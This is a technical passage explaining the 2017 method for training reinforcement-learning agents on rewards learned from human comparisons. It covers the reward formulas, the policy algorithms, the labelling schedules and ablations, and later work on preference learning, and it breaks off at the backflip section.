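Knox and colleagues tested which formula fits real answers by having people recruited online compare short routes of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Before comparing routes, subjects learned these values, expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

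On held-out comparisons, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for random guessing. Regret fits better, but both improve only modestly on guessing, partly because subjects could also answer "same", and no prediction can achieve a loss below 0.69 on a tie. In a second test, on pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed than at the start, which partial return can't explain.

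The choice of formula mattered less for the final behaviour. Both formulas always led to near-optimal driving when the researchers trained on at least a tenth of the comparisons. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret succeeded more often. The test gave partial return an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return did worse than a van moving at random.

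#### How far this applies to the 2017 experiments

Partial return works poorly on a delivery task like this one, because most moves incur about the same penalty until the van arrives. In Half-Cheetah, the robot earns reward at every step for running forwards, so a clip's total reward reflects fairly well how the robot is doing. Even there the formulas can give different results, since clips start in different situations. A robot already at full speed when its clip begins will usually collect more reward than one that starts from a standstill and accelerates perfectly.

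The 2017 instructions pushed raters towards partial return in such cases by telling them to judge only what the clip showed and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent had got there. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much such wording affects answers, again using the delivery task, with nine subjects per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Training people to calculate partial return had a clearer effect, which carried over to a new task. Even there, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the trained group's. The 2017 instructions probably helped, but are unlikely to have made raters ignore what was about to happen.

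One result from 2017 suggests that they did not ignore it. In Enduro, the car-racing game, Christiano and colleagues noticed that people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, although the score counts only cars passed. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, take a different passage as a sign that raters were judging anticipated reward. In that passage, the 2017 paper says that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour usually followed by high reward. But the passage concerns robot runs with 1,400 synthetic labels, and the program that produced those labels compared only the true reward inside each clip. The credit must have come from the way the reward model learned. Training gives the same upward push to the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip, including steps shortly before a reward.

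Synthetic labels of this kind could not have revealed the problem, because they follow the partial-return rule by design. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore has its simulated raters compare whole runs instead of short clips.

#### Why the method works anyway

If people judge by regret, the success of the 2017 method needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the network's output would then approach the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. This is because the loss still raises the output for whatever the raters favour. For the agent five steps from its goal, each step towards the goal would get 0 and each step away would get −2.

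This is a very good reward to train on. The best action in every situation gets 0 and every other action gets less, so the policies that maximise it are exactly those that maximise the true reward. It is also easier to learn from, because the agent no longer has to look ahead to tell whether a step was good. The agent could even skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest output, much as a TAMER agent does.

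The argument is exact only if the network learns the advantage without error, and the missing constant causes trouble here too. If the outputs are all slightly too high, an agent may be able to get a positive total by moving in a loop, and will then loop forever instead of finishing. If they are too low, it may rush to end the run. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, comparing an agent trained on the output as if it were a reward with one that took the highest-rated action. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the total around the best available loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding comparisons that show what happens after a run has ended, with a reward of zero from then on, reduced the error. They still warn against relying on partial return, since a bias towards or away from ending a task often remains.

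#### Alternatives to both formulas

Learning from regret means assuming that the rater knows the best way to act, which is a weakness when the rater is mistaken. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it heads left. A learner that uses regret and knows the grid does not wrap around can only conclude that the rater values the left edge for its own sake.

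They propose adding the rater's estimate of what will follow, right or wrong, to the partial return, and learning that estimate as a separate function. The mistaken belief then affects the learned estimate and not the reward. They prove that this method recovers the rater's goals under certain assumptions about how people's choices between clips relate to what they want in the long run. The method also works if raters judge by partial return alone, since the learned estimate can then be zero.

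Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make the same objection to regret in *SP3O*. In their version, raters need only a rough idea of how well the policy they are watching will go on to do. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret formula to train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Partial return is still the usual assumption. It is simpler to fit, because regret requires estimating the best possible return under a reward function that changes with every update. The choice between the two also matters less for language models, where a rater usually compares two complete answers to the same prompt. Training normally treats each answer as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this removes most of the difference between the formulas.

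## June 2017: training the agent on the learned reward

Once the reward model can score every step, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy. Unlike in ordinary training, the reward changes while the agent learns, because new comparisons keep arriving. The researchers made many of their choices in this half of the method to cope with the changing reward.

### Three processes running at once

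Policy training, labelling and reward-model training run in parallel. Policy training supplies clips for labelling, and labelling supplies comparisons for reward-model training. Reward-model training sends its updated weights back to policy training, which uses them to score the agent's next steps.

The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for the others to finish. This suits their very different speeds. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, but took only about a day to compute. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, they saw at most 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the total. The reward model processed roughly one comparison for every 10 steps the agent took, so it processed each one about 900 times on average.

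Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project in 2018, explains in the notes to the published code how data can pass between the processes. The agent never stops to wait for the rater. If the queue still holds a clip that the labelling process has not collected, the software discards the new clip, since the agent will soon produce more. It never discards a comparison, because a person spent time making it.

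### Why the researchers chose policy gradients

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms are value-based. They learn to estimate the return from each action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. To learn more from each step, they usually store it with its reward in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly.

Those stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gives the Seaquest submarine 0.5 for surfacing, and later comparisons lower this to −0.2. The buffer may still hold thousands of steps marked 0.5, and the agent will keep learning from them. The policy-gradient methods in the 2017 study avoid this by collecting a fresh batch of play for each update, scoring it with the current reward model and then discarding it. Christiano and colleagues chose these methods because they wanted an algorithm that would tolerate changes in the reward,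 and because the methods had already worked in imitation learning, which has a similar problem.

The disadvantage is that the agent needs far more experience. A changing reward does not rule out value-based methods, however. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the replay buffer and recalculated every stored reward whenever the reward model changed, a technique Kaufmann and Weng trace to Ibarz and colleagues (2018). On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method built on PPO, a later policy-gradient algorithm, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also explored differently at the start, but in a separate test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards significantly improved performance by itself.

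### TRPO: limiting each change to the policy

For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, had tested on a similar hopping robot. A batch of play shows which actions went better than expected, but only in the situations that the old policy reached. A very different policy will reach other situations, so a large update can make the robot worse even when the batch suggests an improvement. TRPO looks for the best new policy within a fixed distance of the old one:

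maximise E[ (π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)) · A ]

subject to E[ KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ] ≤ δ.

As before, π(a | o) is the probability of action a after observation o, and A is the advantage of that action. If an action with an advantage of 0.27 goes from a probability of 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25 and the action's contribution rises from 0.27 to 0.34. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

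Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which allows only a small change per update. For example, a policy for a robot with one joint might output an average force and add random noise with standard deviation σ. If the average shifts by d and the noise stays the same, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). A limit of 0.01 therefore allows the average to shift by about 0.14σ per update, if the shift is the same in every situation.

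The idea comes from a proof that a policy's true return can't fall if each update maximises the estimated gain minus a penalty. The penalty is the largest divergence in any situation, multiplied by 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the size of the largest advantage. With the 2017 robots' γ of 0.995, the multiplier is about 159,000ε, which would make the updates too small to be useful. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average divergence, which gives up the strict guarantee but works better in practice. In their tests, TRPO taught both the hopper and the walker to move forward, but an otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty taught neither.

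The limit applies to each update separately, so the policy can still move a long way over hundreds of updates. The KL penalty later used with language models instead measures the distance from the model at the start of training.

TRPO's small steps also keep a policy from losing its randomness too quickly, which is normally enough to make the agent explore. Christiano and colleagues found that this could fail with a changing reward. By the time the reward model learns that some movement is good, the policy may have almost stopped trying it. They therefore added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for staying random. Entropy is

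H = −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o),

summed over the possible actions. With two actions, it is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. The researchers gave the bonus a weight of 0.01, or 0.001 for the Swimmer robot. It was the only setting they adjusted in either algorithm, having taken the rest from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A2C: sixteen games at once

For Atari, the researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a version of the A3C algorithm. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C. Successive steps of a game look much alike, so a network that trains on one stretch of play at a time can become unstable. A replay buffer solves this by mixing old and new steps. A3C and A2C instead have several workers play separate copies of the game, so each update covers a variety of situations.

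In the 2017 experiments, 16 workers each played five steps, and the algorithm then updated the policy using all 80. Besides the policy (the actor), A2C trains an estimate of the return to be expected from each situation (the critic). The advantage of the first action in a five-step stretch is

A = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V(o₅) − V(o₀),

where the r's are predicted rewards and V is the critic's estimate. Suppose that V(o₀) is 0.10, the first four rewards are 0, the fifth is 0.05 and V(o₅) is 0.20. With γ at 0.99, the advantage is 0.048 + 0.190 − 0.10, or about 0.14, so the first action becomes more likely.

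The critic's estimate appears twice. V(o₀) is the baseline, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. V(o₅) estimates all the reward after the fifth step, and errors in it do affect the average direction. After the reward model changes, the five rewards are up to date, but V(o₅) partly reflects the old reward until the critic adjusts. A2C can therefore handle a changing reward, but its updates can be biased during that period.

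In A3C, each worker updates the shared network whenever it is ready, whereas A2C waits for all the workers and averages their results. Some researchers had wondered whether the irregular timing helped A3C learn. OpenAI saw no evidence that it did, and its A2C implementation performed better than its asynchronous ones.

### Putting the reward on a fixed scale

Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the reward, as the previous section showed. They also give it a scale that has little to do with what the agent needs. If raters almost always agree with the reward model, training can push its outputs further apart to make the raters' answers more probable. The spread of the rewards could therefore grow during a run even though the goal had not changed, and the agent would then make larger updates.

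Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. For example, predicted rewards of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 for three steps would become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for a robot, and −0.06, 0 and 0.06 for an Atari game. The software also normalised each of the three reward models' outputs separately before averaging them, so that a model with unusually large outputs would not dominate the average.

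Scaling the predicted Atari rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 let the researchers keep the learning rate and entropy bonus that worked with real scores. Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and most steps earn nothing. If a game gives a reward once every 400 steps, equally often +1 and −1, the reward per step has a standard deviation of 0.05. With a standard deviation of 1, the predicted rewards would have been 20 times larger and the entropy bonus would have mattered much less.

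### When to ask for comparisons

No trained policy exists at the start, so the first clips the rater sees come from an agent acting at random. Comparisons of these clips made up 25% of the total for the robots (175 of 700) and a fixed 500 for Atari. In *rl-teacher*, the code OpenAI later released, the agent waits to start learning until a person has labelled the initial clips and the reward model has trained on them.

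Random behaviour can be hard to judge because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it covers few situations and rarely looks like an attempt at anything. Their agents therefore began by exploring without human feedback, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the rater would have more to choose between in the first clips.

For Atari, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 epochs, or passes through its data, before the agent began learning. They did this to keep the agent from irreversibly learning a bad policy from an untrained model. For example, if an untrained model happens to give high reward when a submarine sits in a corner, the agent may learn to keep it there and stop producing clips that would show the rater better play.

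After that, the software asked for comparisons less and less often. For the robots, the labelling rate after T frames, as a fraction of the initial rate, was

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000).

Under this formula, the rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million frames and a tenth after 18 million. The first 2 million frames, the next 4 million and the next 8 million each produce the same number of comparisons. The Atari schedule used 5 million instead of 2 million in the formula and lowered the rate every 5 million frames, so the rate was about half its initial value after 5 million frames and about a tenth after 45 million.

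Early comparisons give the agent a useful reward sooner, but later ones are needed to cover situations that only a better policy reaches. As a compromise, the researchers requested comparisons at a declining rate. Human raters followed this rate only approximately, and the researchers attribute the uneven progress of their Hopper run to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old comparisons would not outweigh new ones. By the end of a run with 5,500 comparisons, it had dropped the first 2,500, including all 500 from the random policy. This kept the training data close to the agent's recent behaviour, but the model risked losing what it had learned from earlier comparisons. Stopping the comparisons early caused worse problems, which a later section describes.

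### Removing hints about the goal

The researchers hid the score and other clues so that the agent could learn the goal only from comparisons. Episode endings needed the most care, because an agent can learn the task from them even if its reward model has learned nothing.

If falling over ends the episode and the reward model gives Hopper 0.1 at every step, whatever it does, the agent will learn to balance. With γ at 0.995, staying upright forever gives a return of 0.1 × 200, or 20, while falling after 100 steps gives only about 7.9. It will look as though the agent learned to balance from the comparisons. If the model gives −0.1 at every step instead, the agent will learn to fall over as soon as possible.

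*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate people, checks for this bias with two tiny tasks. In both, the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm with a built-in bias toward ending episodes will do well on the second and badly on the first. The documentation for `imitation`, a software library for such algorithms, warns against environments in which the length of an episode depends on what happens in it.

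Christiano and colleagues replaced the endings of robot episodes with penalties, so every episode had the same length. Atari games still restarted after they ended, but the agent treated the run as one continuous game. When a program supplied the comparisons, it counted the end of a game as a penalty, except in Pong. The paper doesn't explain the exception, but the reason may be that a game of Pong can end with the agent winning.

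Fixed-length episodes also make training less efficient. The *imitation* documentation notes that if an episode ends once its outcome is settled, the agent spends more of its training in situations where its actions still matter. A Hopper that falls early in a fixed-length episode may spend the rest of it on the ground.

Removing the torque penalty also made the comparison between human and synthetic labels fairer, because only a program reading the true reward could have accounted for torques.

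### Rahtz's reproduction

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) reports that the project took about eight months, although Rahtz had planned for three and meant that as a pessimistic estimate. Cloud computing cost about $850, whereas Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of one Atari run at about $25. OpenAI says its own release has fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents, but most of Rahtz's time went on debugging. Getting the system to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

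The game images went into both the policy and the reward model, but Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them for the reward model. This was the worst fault, and it took a couple of months to find. The normalisation of the predicted rewards also contained a mistake. Training kept failing even though the reward model predicted the comparisons well. That accuracy is a weak check because it depends only on which clip in a pair has the higher total reward, while the agent needs sensible rewards at every step and on a steady scale.

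Training improved far more than expected when Rahtz gave the network the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the unchanging background, so the improvement suggested a problem with how the software scaled the images. Dropout was also mistakenly switching off different units for the two clips in a pair. Correcting this made training fail completely, although the reward model's accuracy looked exactly the same.

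Results also depended on luck. When Rahtz repeated a successful run three times on the simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, only one succeeded. Training an agent to play Pong took about 10 hours on 16 workers, so three repetitions would use about 480 hours of processor time.

Rahtz's finished system learned the dot task and Pong from synthetic labels, and learned from human comparisons to keep level with other cars in Enduro. The Enduro agent needed about two and a half hours, including an hour in which a person made the first 500 comparisons. The code used a single reward model, randomly chosen pairs of clips and a constant labelling rate, and left out the penalty on large weights and the 10% allowance for raters' mistakes. The three tasks therefore did not need the features he simplified or omitted, but they were fairly easy, and he had shortened Enduro so that the weather,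 which had confused the original agent, never changed.

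## Results on robots and Atari games, and which components mattered

On each task, Christiano and colleagues compared agents trained on human comparisons, on synthetic labels and on the true reward. The program that made the synthetic labels always chose the clip with the higher true reward, or a tie if the two were equal. The researchers wanted to do nearly as well as training on the true reward while using much less information, and did not expect to do better.

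### Eight robot tasks

Besides Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Reacher, the tasks included a two-legged walker, a swimmer, and carts that balance one or two pendulums. People made 700 comparisons for each task, and the program made 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 comparisons, the agents' average scores nearly matched those of agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.

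An agent can score higher on a reward it never sees if the learned reward is easier to learn from. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Training has this effect because it gives some credit to steps that usually come shortly before a reward, as the section on the reward model explained.

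Human comparisons were usually a little less useful than synthetic ones. On some tasks, 700 human comparisons helped only about as much as 350 synthetic ones, while on others there was no difference.

Ant was the exception, because human comparisons did much better than synthetic ones. The contractors' guide told them to put standing upright ahead of speed, which turned out to help the robot learn. The true reward, on which the synthetic comparisons were based, also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The advantage seems to have come more from the guide's instructions than from the contractors' own judgement.

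The human results are less well supported than the others. Each curve for synthetic labels or the true reward averages five runs, but each human-labelled result comes from a single run. This kind of training depends heavily on luck, as Rahtz's repeated runs showed, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports the average of the middle half of its runs because outliers are common in preference learning. One of the researchers also labelled Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short in 2017, so the finding that people unfamiliar with the method can teach these robots rests on six runs.

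### Seven Atari games

For each Atari game, contractors made 5,500 comparisons. The results for synthetic labels and for the true score are each averages of three runs, while the human results are again from single runs. The 2017 paper's text lists 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, but these numbers appear to have been copied from the robot section, since the results it then describes start at 3,300 labels.

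The agents found these games harder than the robot tasks, even with a program answering every question:

| Game | Agents trained on synthetic labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to training on the true score with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually did nearly as well as with the true score, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never caught up |
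| Enduro | Had difficulty learning, as did agents trained on the true score |

On most Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons matched about 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because contractors made mistakes, different contractors on the same run judged by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven rates. When a contractor makes many comparisons in one sitting, they all show the agent at roughly the same stage of learning, which leaves fewer for later stages. Better organisation of the labelling could fix the last two problems.

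#### Qbert and Breakout

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human comparisons never learned to clear the first level. Agents trained on synthetic labels eventually did almost as well as those trained on the true score, so the reward model could learn this game from clips of the same length. The problem was probably the human answers, and the researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. With only one run, they could not rule out bad luck.

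In Breakout, agents trained on synthetic labels scored 20, or 50 with enough labels, but did worse than agents trained on the true score. Human error therefore cannot fully explain the weak results on this game.

DeepMind's announcement is more negative than the paper about both games. In it, Leike and colleagues write that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout, while the paper describes the progress on Breakout as substantial. Both accounts can be true if the announcement refers only to human comparisons, because the paper's Breakout scores are for synthetic labels. "Failed to work at all" is too strong as a description of the method in general.

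#### Enduro

In Enduro, the score goes up only when the player passes another car, and an agent that moves at random rarely does. An agent trained on the true score therefore has almost nothing to learn from at first. Synthetic labels have the same weakness, because a clip in which the agent is catching up with a car scores the same as one in which it is falling behind. Human raters tended to prefer the first. The agent trained on their preferences outperformed one trained on the true score with A3C, the algorithm family used for all the Atari agents. Its results were comparable to those of DQN, an earlier value-based algorithm from DeepMind, and Leike and colleagues also call them superhuman.

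On Enduro, unlike on Ant, the useful shaping came from the raters, since their instructions covered only passing as many cars as possible and avoiding being passed. Later researchers often treat an agent trained on the true reward as the best result a preference-learning method can achieve. *SENIOR* (2025), which tests a way of choosing questions on six simulated robot-arm tasks, describes its setup this way. Such an agent is a convenient point of comparison, but the Enduro result shows that an agent trained on preferences can do better.

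### How much people watched, and what it cost

Raters saw at most 0.55% of an Atari agent's steps, which agrees with the figure of less than 1% in the published paper's abstract. But the abstract on the conference's proceedings page and DeepMind's announcement both give about 0.1%. At that rate, people would have made only 1,000 comparisons per Atari run. The lower figure may come from dividing by the game's frames instead of the agent's steps. Each step lasts four frames, so raters saw about 275,000 images out of 200 million frames, or 0.14%. The 0.55% figure is the better measure of how much of an agent's behaviour people reviewed.

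Christiano and colleagues also estimated that computing cost $25, for about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card at $700 a month. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of comparisons would thus save $18 of the $61 total. They concluded that they were already reaching diminishing returns from reducing human feedback, because computing cost nearly as much as labour.

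That conclusion is reasonable for someone training one agent, but less so for research, where every small change to a method needs many runs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rejected human raters as too slow for this purpose in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning. They compared two algorithms on four tasks with ten runs each, or 80 runs in total. At an hour of labelling per run, that one comparison would take a person two weeks of full-time work. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from preferences still uses a program in place of people because of the cost.

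### Removing one component at a time

To find out which parts of the 2017 method mattered, the researchers ran an ablation study, removing or replacing parts one at a time. They used 700 synthetic labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs for most Atari results. Collecting all the comparisons before training, instead of throughout it, worked particularly badly and led to reward hacking, which a later section covers.

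#### Scores in place of comparisons

In one test, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though a score contains more information than a choice between two clips.

The researchers attribute this to rewards that vary too much in size. The reward model in this test minimised the squared error of its predictions. If it predicts 90 for a clip that earned 100, and −2 for a clip that earned 2, the squared errors are 100 and 16. Training then concentrates on the first clip, although the model already rates it highly, and does less to correct the second prediction, which has the wrong sign. Comparisons avoid this problem, because predicting 90 instead of 100 makes hardly any difference when the first clip is compared with one that earned 50.

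In the Atari games, the researchers clipped the rewards, so the model effectively only had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. Using scores gave clearly different results from using comparisons in individual games, but neither was better overall.

This test also favoured scores, because the program's numbers were exact, whereas people find it hard to score clips consistently.

#### Single frames in place of clips

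The researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of clips, but only for the robots, since the Atari reward model needs several successive images anyway. They would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, so they reduce the number of answers needed but increase the amount of video a person has to watch.

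Two later studies found the same benefit from clips. Lee and colleagues, testing PEBBLE on a simulated four-legged robot, got better results from longer clips than from single steps. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a version of Half-Cheetah for two simulated raters with conflicting goals, one preferring speed and the other saving energy. With 300 comparisons per rater, agents trained on clips of 1 or 35 steps learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, and agents trained on 50-step clips then overtook them.

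Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour shown in each question matters much more than which clips it contains. But a program can judge a 50-step clip as quickly as a single step, while a person takes longer, so the advantage of longer clips would be smaller per hour of a person's time.

#### Ensembles, regularisation and the allowance for mistakes

In separate tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the three reward models with one and removed the penalty on large weights. They plotted the results but did not discuss them in the text. The first test is hard to interpret because it changed two things. With only one model, there was no disagreement to measure, so the researchers also had to choose clips at random, and either change could have affected performance. Rahtz's reproduction used neither multiple reward models nor the penalty, but its tasks were fairly easy.

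Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, found a small weight penalty necessary when training an agent to play part of a commercial 3D game. Without it, the predicted rewards for the best and worst runs became too extreme. The 2017 researchers controlled the same growth in scale by rescaling the predicted rewards.

The 2017 ablations did not test the 10% allowance for raters' mistakes. Synthetic labels could not have shown its value, because the program that produced them never made mistakes. *B-Pref* addressed this gap with simulated raters with human weaknesses. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often gets close pairs wrong. A third is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for only 0.9¹⁰, or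 about 35%, of its value. Others declare a tie when two clips are similar, or skip a pair if neither clip shows anything good.

Ties and skipped pairs did no harm, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than a strict choice every time. Wrong answers were much more damaging. Both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often performed poorly with raters that gave wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the model to treat the answers as less certain and is similar to the 2017 allowance, but it did not help. *LEMUR* was more robust and still performed reasonably with up to 15% of the answers reversed. However, it used 3,900 comparisons per rater by default, and mistakes are easier to average out over many comparisons.

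### Does it matter which clips people compare?

In some of the 2017 tasks, choosing the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz et al., 2018) found that it worked no better than random choice.

In later work, whether choosing uncertain pairs helped depended on the task. Lee and colleagues compared random choice with two ways of finding such pairs: disagreement, as in 2017, and a predicted probability closest to 50%. Both helped on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. *B-Pref* confirmed the result for the four-legged robot and added a method that spreads its questions over as many different kinds of behaviour as possible. This method was no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

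*B-Pref* also found that uncertain pairs produced more ties than random pairs, yet the agents trained on them scored higher. A tie still trains the reward model to value two clips equally, which is useful if it had predicted a difference. But the simulated rater recognised ties reliably, whereas a person who can't see a difference may guess. *PB²* (2025) has its simulated raters answer at random when the returns of two clips are close, and treats those results as the more realistic ones. Choosing uncertain pairs may therefore look better with synthetic labels than it would with people.

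#### Disagreement and information gain

Disagreement is also a crude measure of how much an answer would teach the reward model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared it with information gain, which is

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a prediction that the rater will choose clip 1 with probability p. It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The first term measures how uncertain the models are as a group, and the second measures how much of that uncertainty would remain if one of them were known to be right.

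Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of clips, and 0.52, 0.49 and 0.49 for another. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the first term is 1 bit. For the first pair, the second term is about 0.65, which leaves a gain of 0.35 bits. For the second pair, it is almost exactly 1, so the gain is less than 0.001 bits. Zhou and Biyik's version of disagreement depends only on which clip each model would choose. The models split two to one on both pairs, so the pairs are equally good by that measure.

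The researchers tested five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 tasks, with only 60 comparisons per task. All five did at least as well as with random comparisons when the researchers chose comparisons by information gain, but not all five did when they chose by disagreement or by the most uncertain predictions. One of the five was a new method that can draw many plausible reward models without training each one separately. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

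Better questions made less difference to the final behaviour. Policies trained on the reward models from all five methods performed about equally well, and matched or did slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. This may be a weak test, because the tasks came from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from which agents learn without acting themselves. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids most of D4RL because earlier work had shown that agents can get high returns there even with incorrect rewards.

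Other recent results are similarly mixed. For one of the methods that *OPRIDE* (2026) uses as a baseline, disagreement was the best way of choosing pairs. Adikari and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, as the 2017 software did, and kept the most uncertain ones. This gave a consistent but modest gain over random choice, and they used random pairs for their main experiments. A team with limited time would thus have lost little by leaving out the 2017 selection rule.

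### Learning from fewer comparisons

The larger reductions in labeling since 2017 have come from other changes. PEBBLE reused old experience and explored early, which let it match training on the true reward on three walking and running tasks using 1,400 synthetic labels. The updated version of the 2017 method fell short even with up to 2,100. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. Adding the early exploration to the 2017 method improved its results on two of the three walking and running tasks.

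The timing of the questions seems to matter less. *B-Pref* compared a declining rate of questions, like the one used in 2017, with constant and increasing rates. With the same total number of labels, no schedule had a large advantage on most tasks.

Lee and colleagues also acted as raters themselves. They taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with about 900 in the 2017 work. In another test, an agent trained on Walker's built-in reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, while an agent trained on 200 human comparisons walked on both. Scoring the agents by the built-in reward would have shown no benefit from human feedback, because that reward did not measure what the researchers wanted.

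Starting from a network already trained on the environment can also reduce the number of labels needed. Jelley and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of people playing the 3D game, then built the reward model on top of that agent's network. With about 100 synthetic comparisons, the reward model predicted more than 90% of new comparisons correctly. A version that used random features of the images instead did worse at every number of comparisons. The task was simple, since the agent only had to reach one particular launch pad out of three, but reward models for language models are built the same way, usually starting as a copy of a trained language model.

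Demonstrations can also help. *Search-Based Credit Assignment* combines one expert demonstration with 100 or 200 comparisons and performs well on robot-arm tasks. Without demonstrations, Adikari and colleagues trained adequate policies with 260 comparisons per simulated rater, although more comparisons gave better results.

Almost all of these numbers come from comparisons that programs made using the true reward, and results with people are less encouraging. When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from crowd workers, none of their five methods predicted the workers' answers well. They attribute this to differences between the workers, which a model of a single rater can't represent. In *LEMUR*, two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. One preferred fast running, and the agent trained on those answers developed long, bounding strides. The other preferred calm, low-effort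 movement, and the resulting agent developed a low, crouched gait. But both raters knew the method and the task well, as Lee and colleagues did when they taught the backflip. The 2017 contractors had only a short guide, so their comparisons were a harder test.

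## The backflip and other behaviours that had no score

The standard robot tasks and Atari games all have a built-in reward, so agents can learn them without human feedback. Christiano and colleagues wrote that such feedback is ultimately meant for tasks with no available reward function. They tried training agents to do a backflip, run on one leg, and drive in Enduro in a way that the game's score discourages. They kept the settings from the other experiments but made the comparisons themselves instead of using contractors.

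### The backflip

Hopper's built-in reward gives the one-legged robot points for moving forward and staying upright. A backflip turns the robot upside down mid-jump, so that reward was no use for teaching it.

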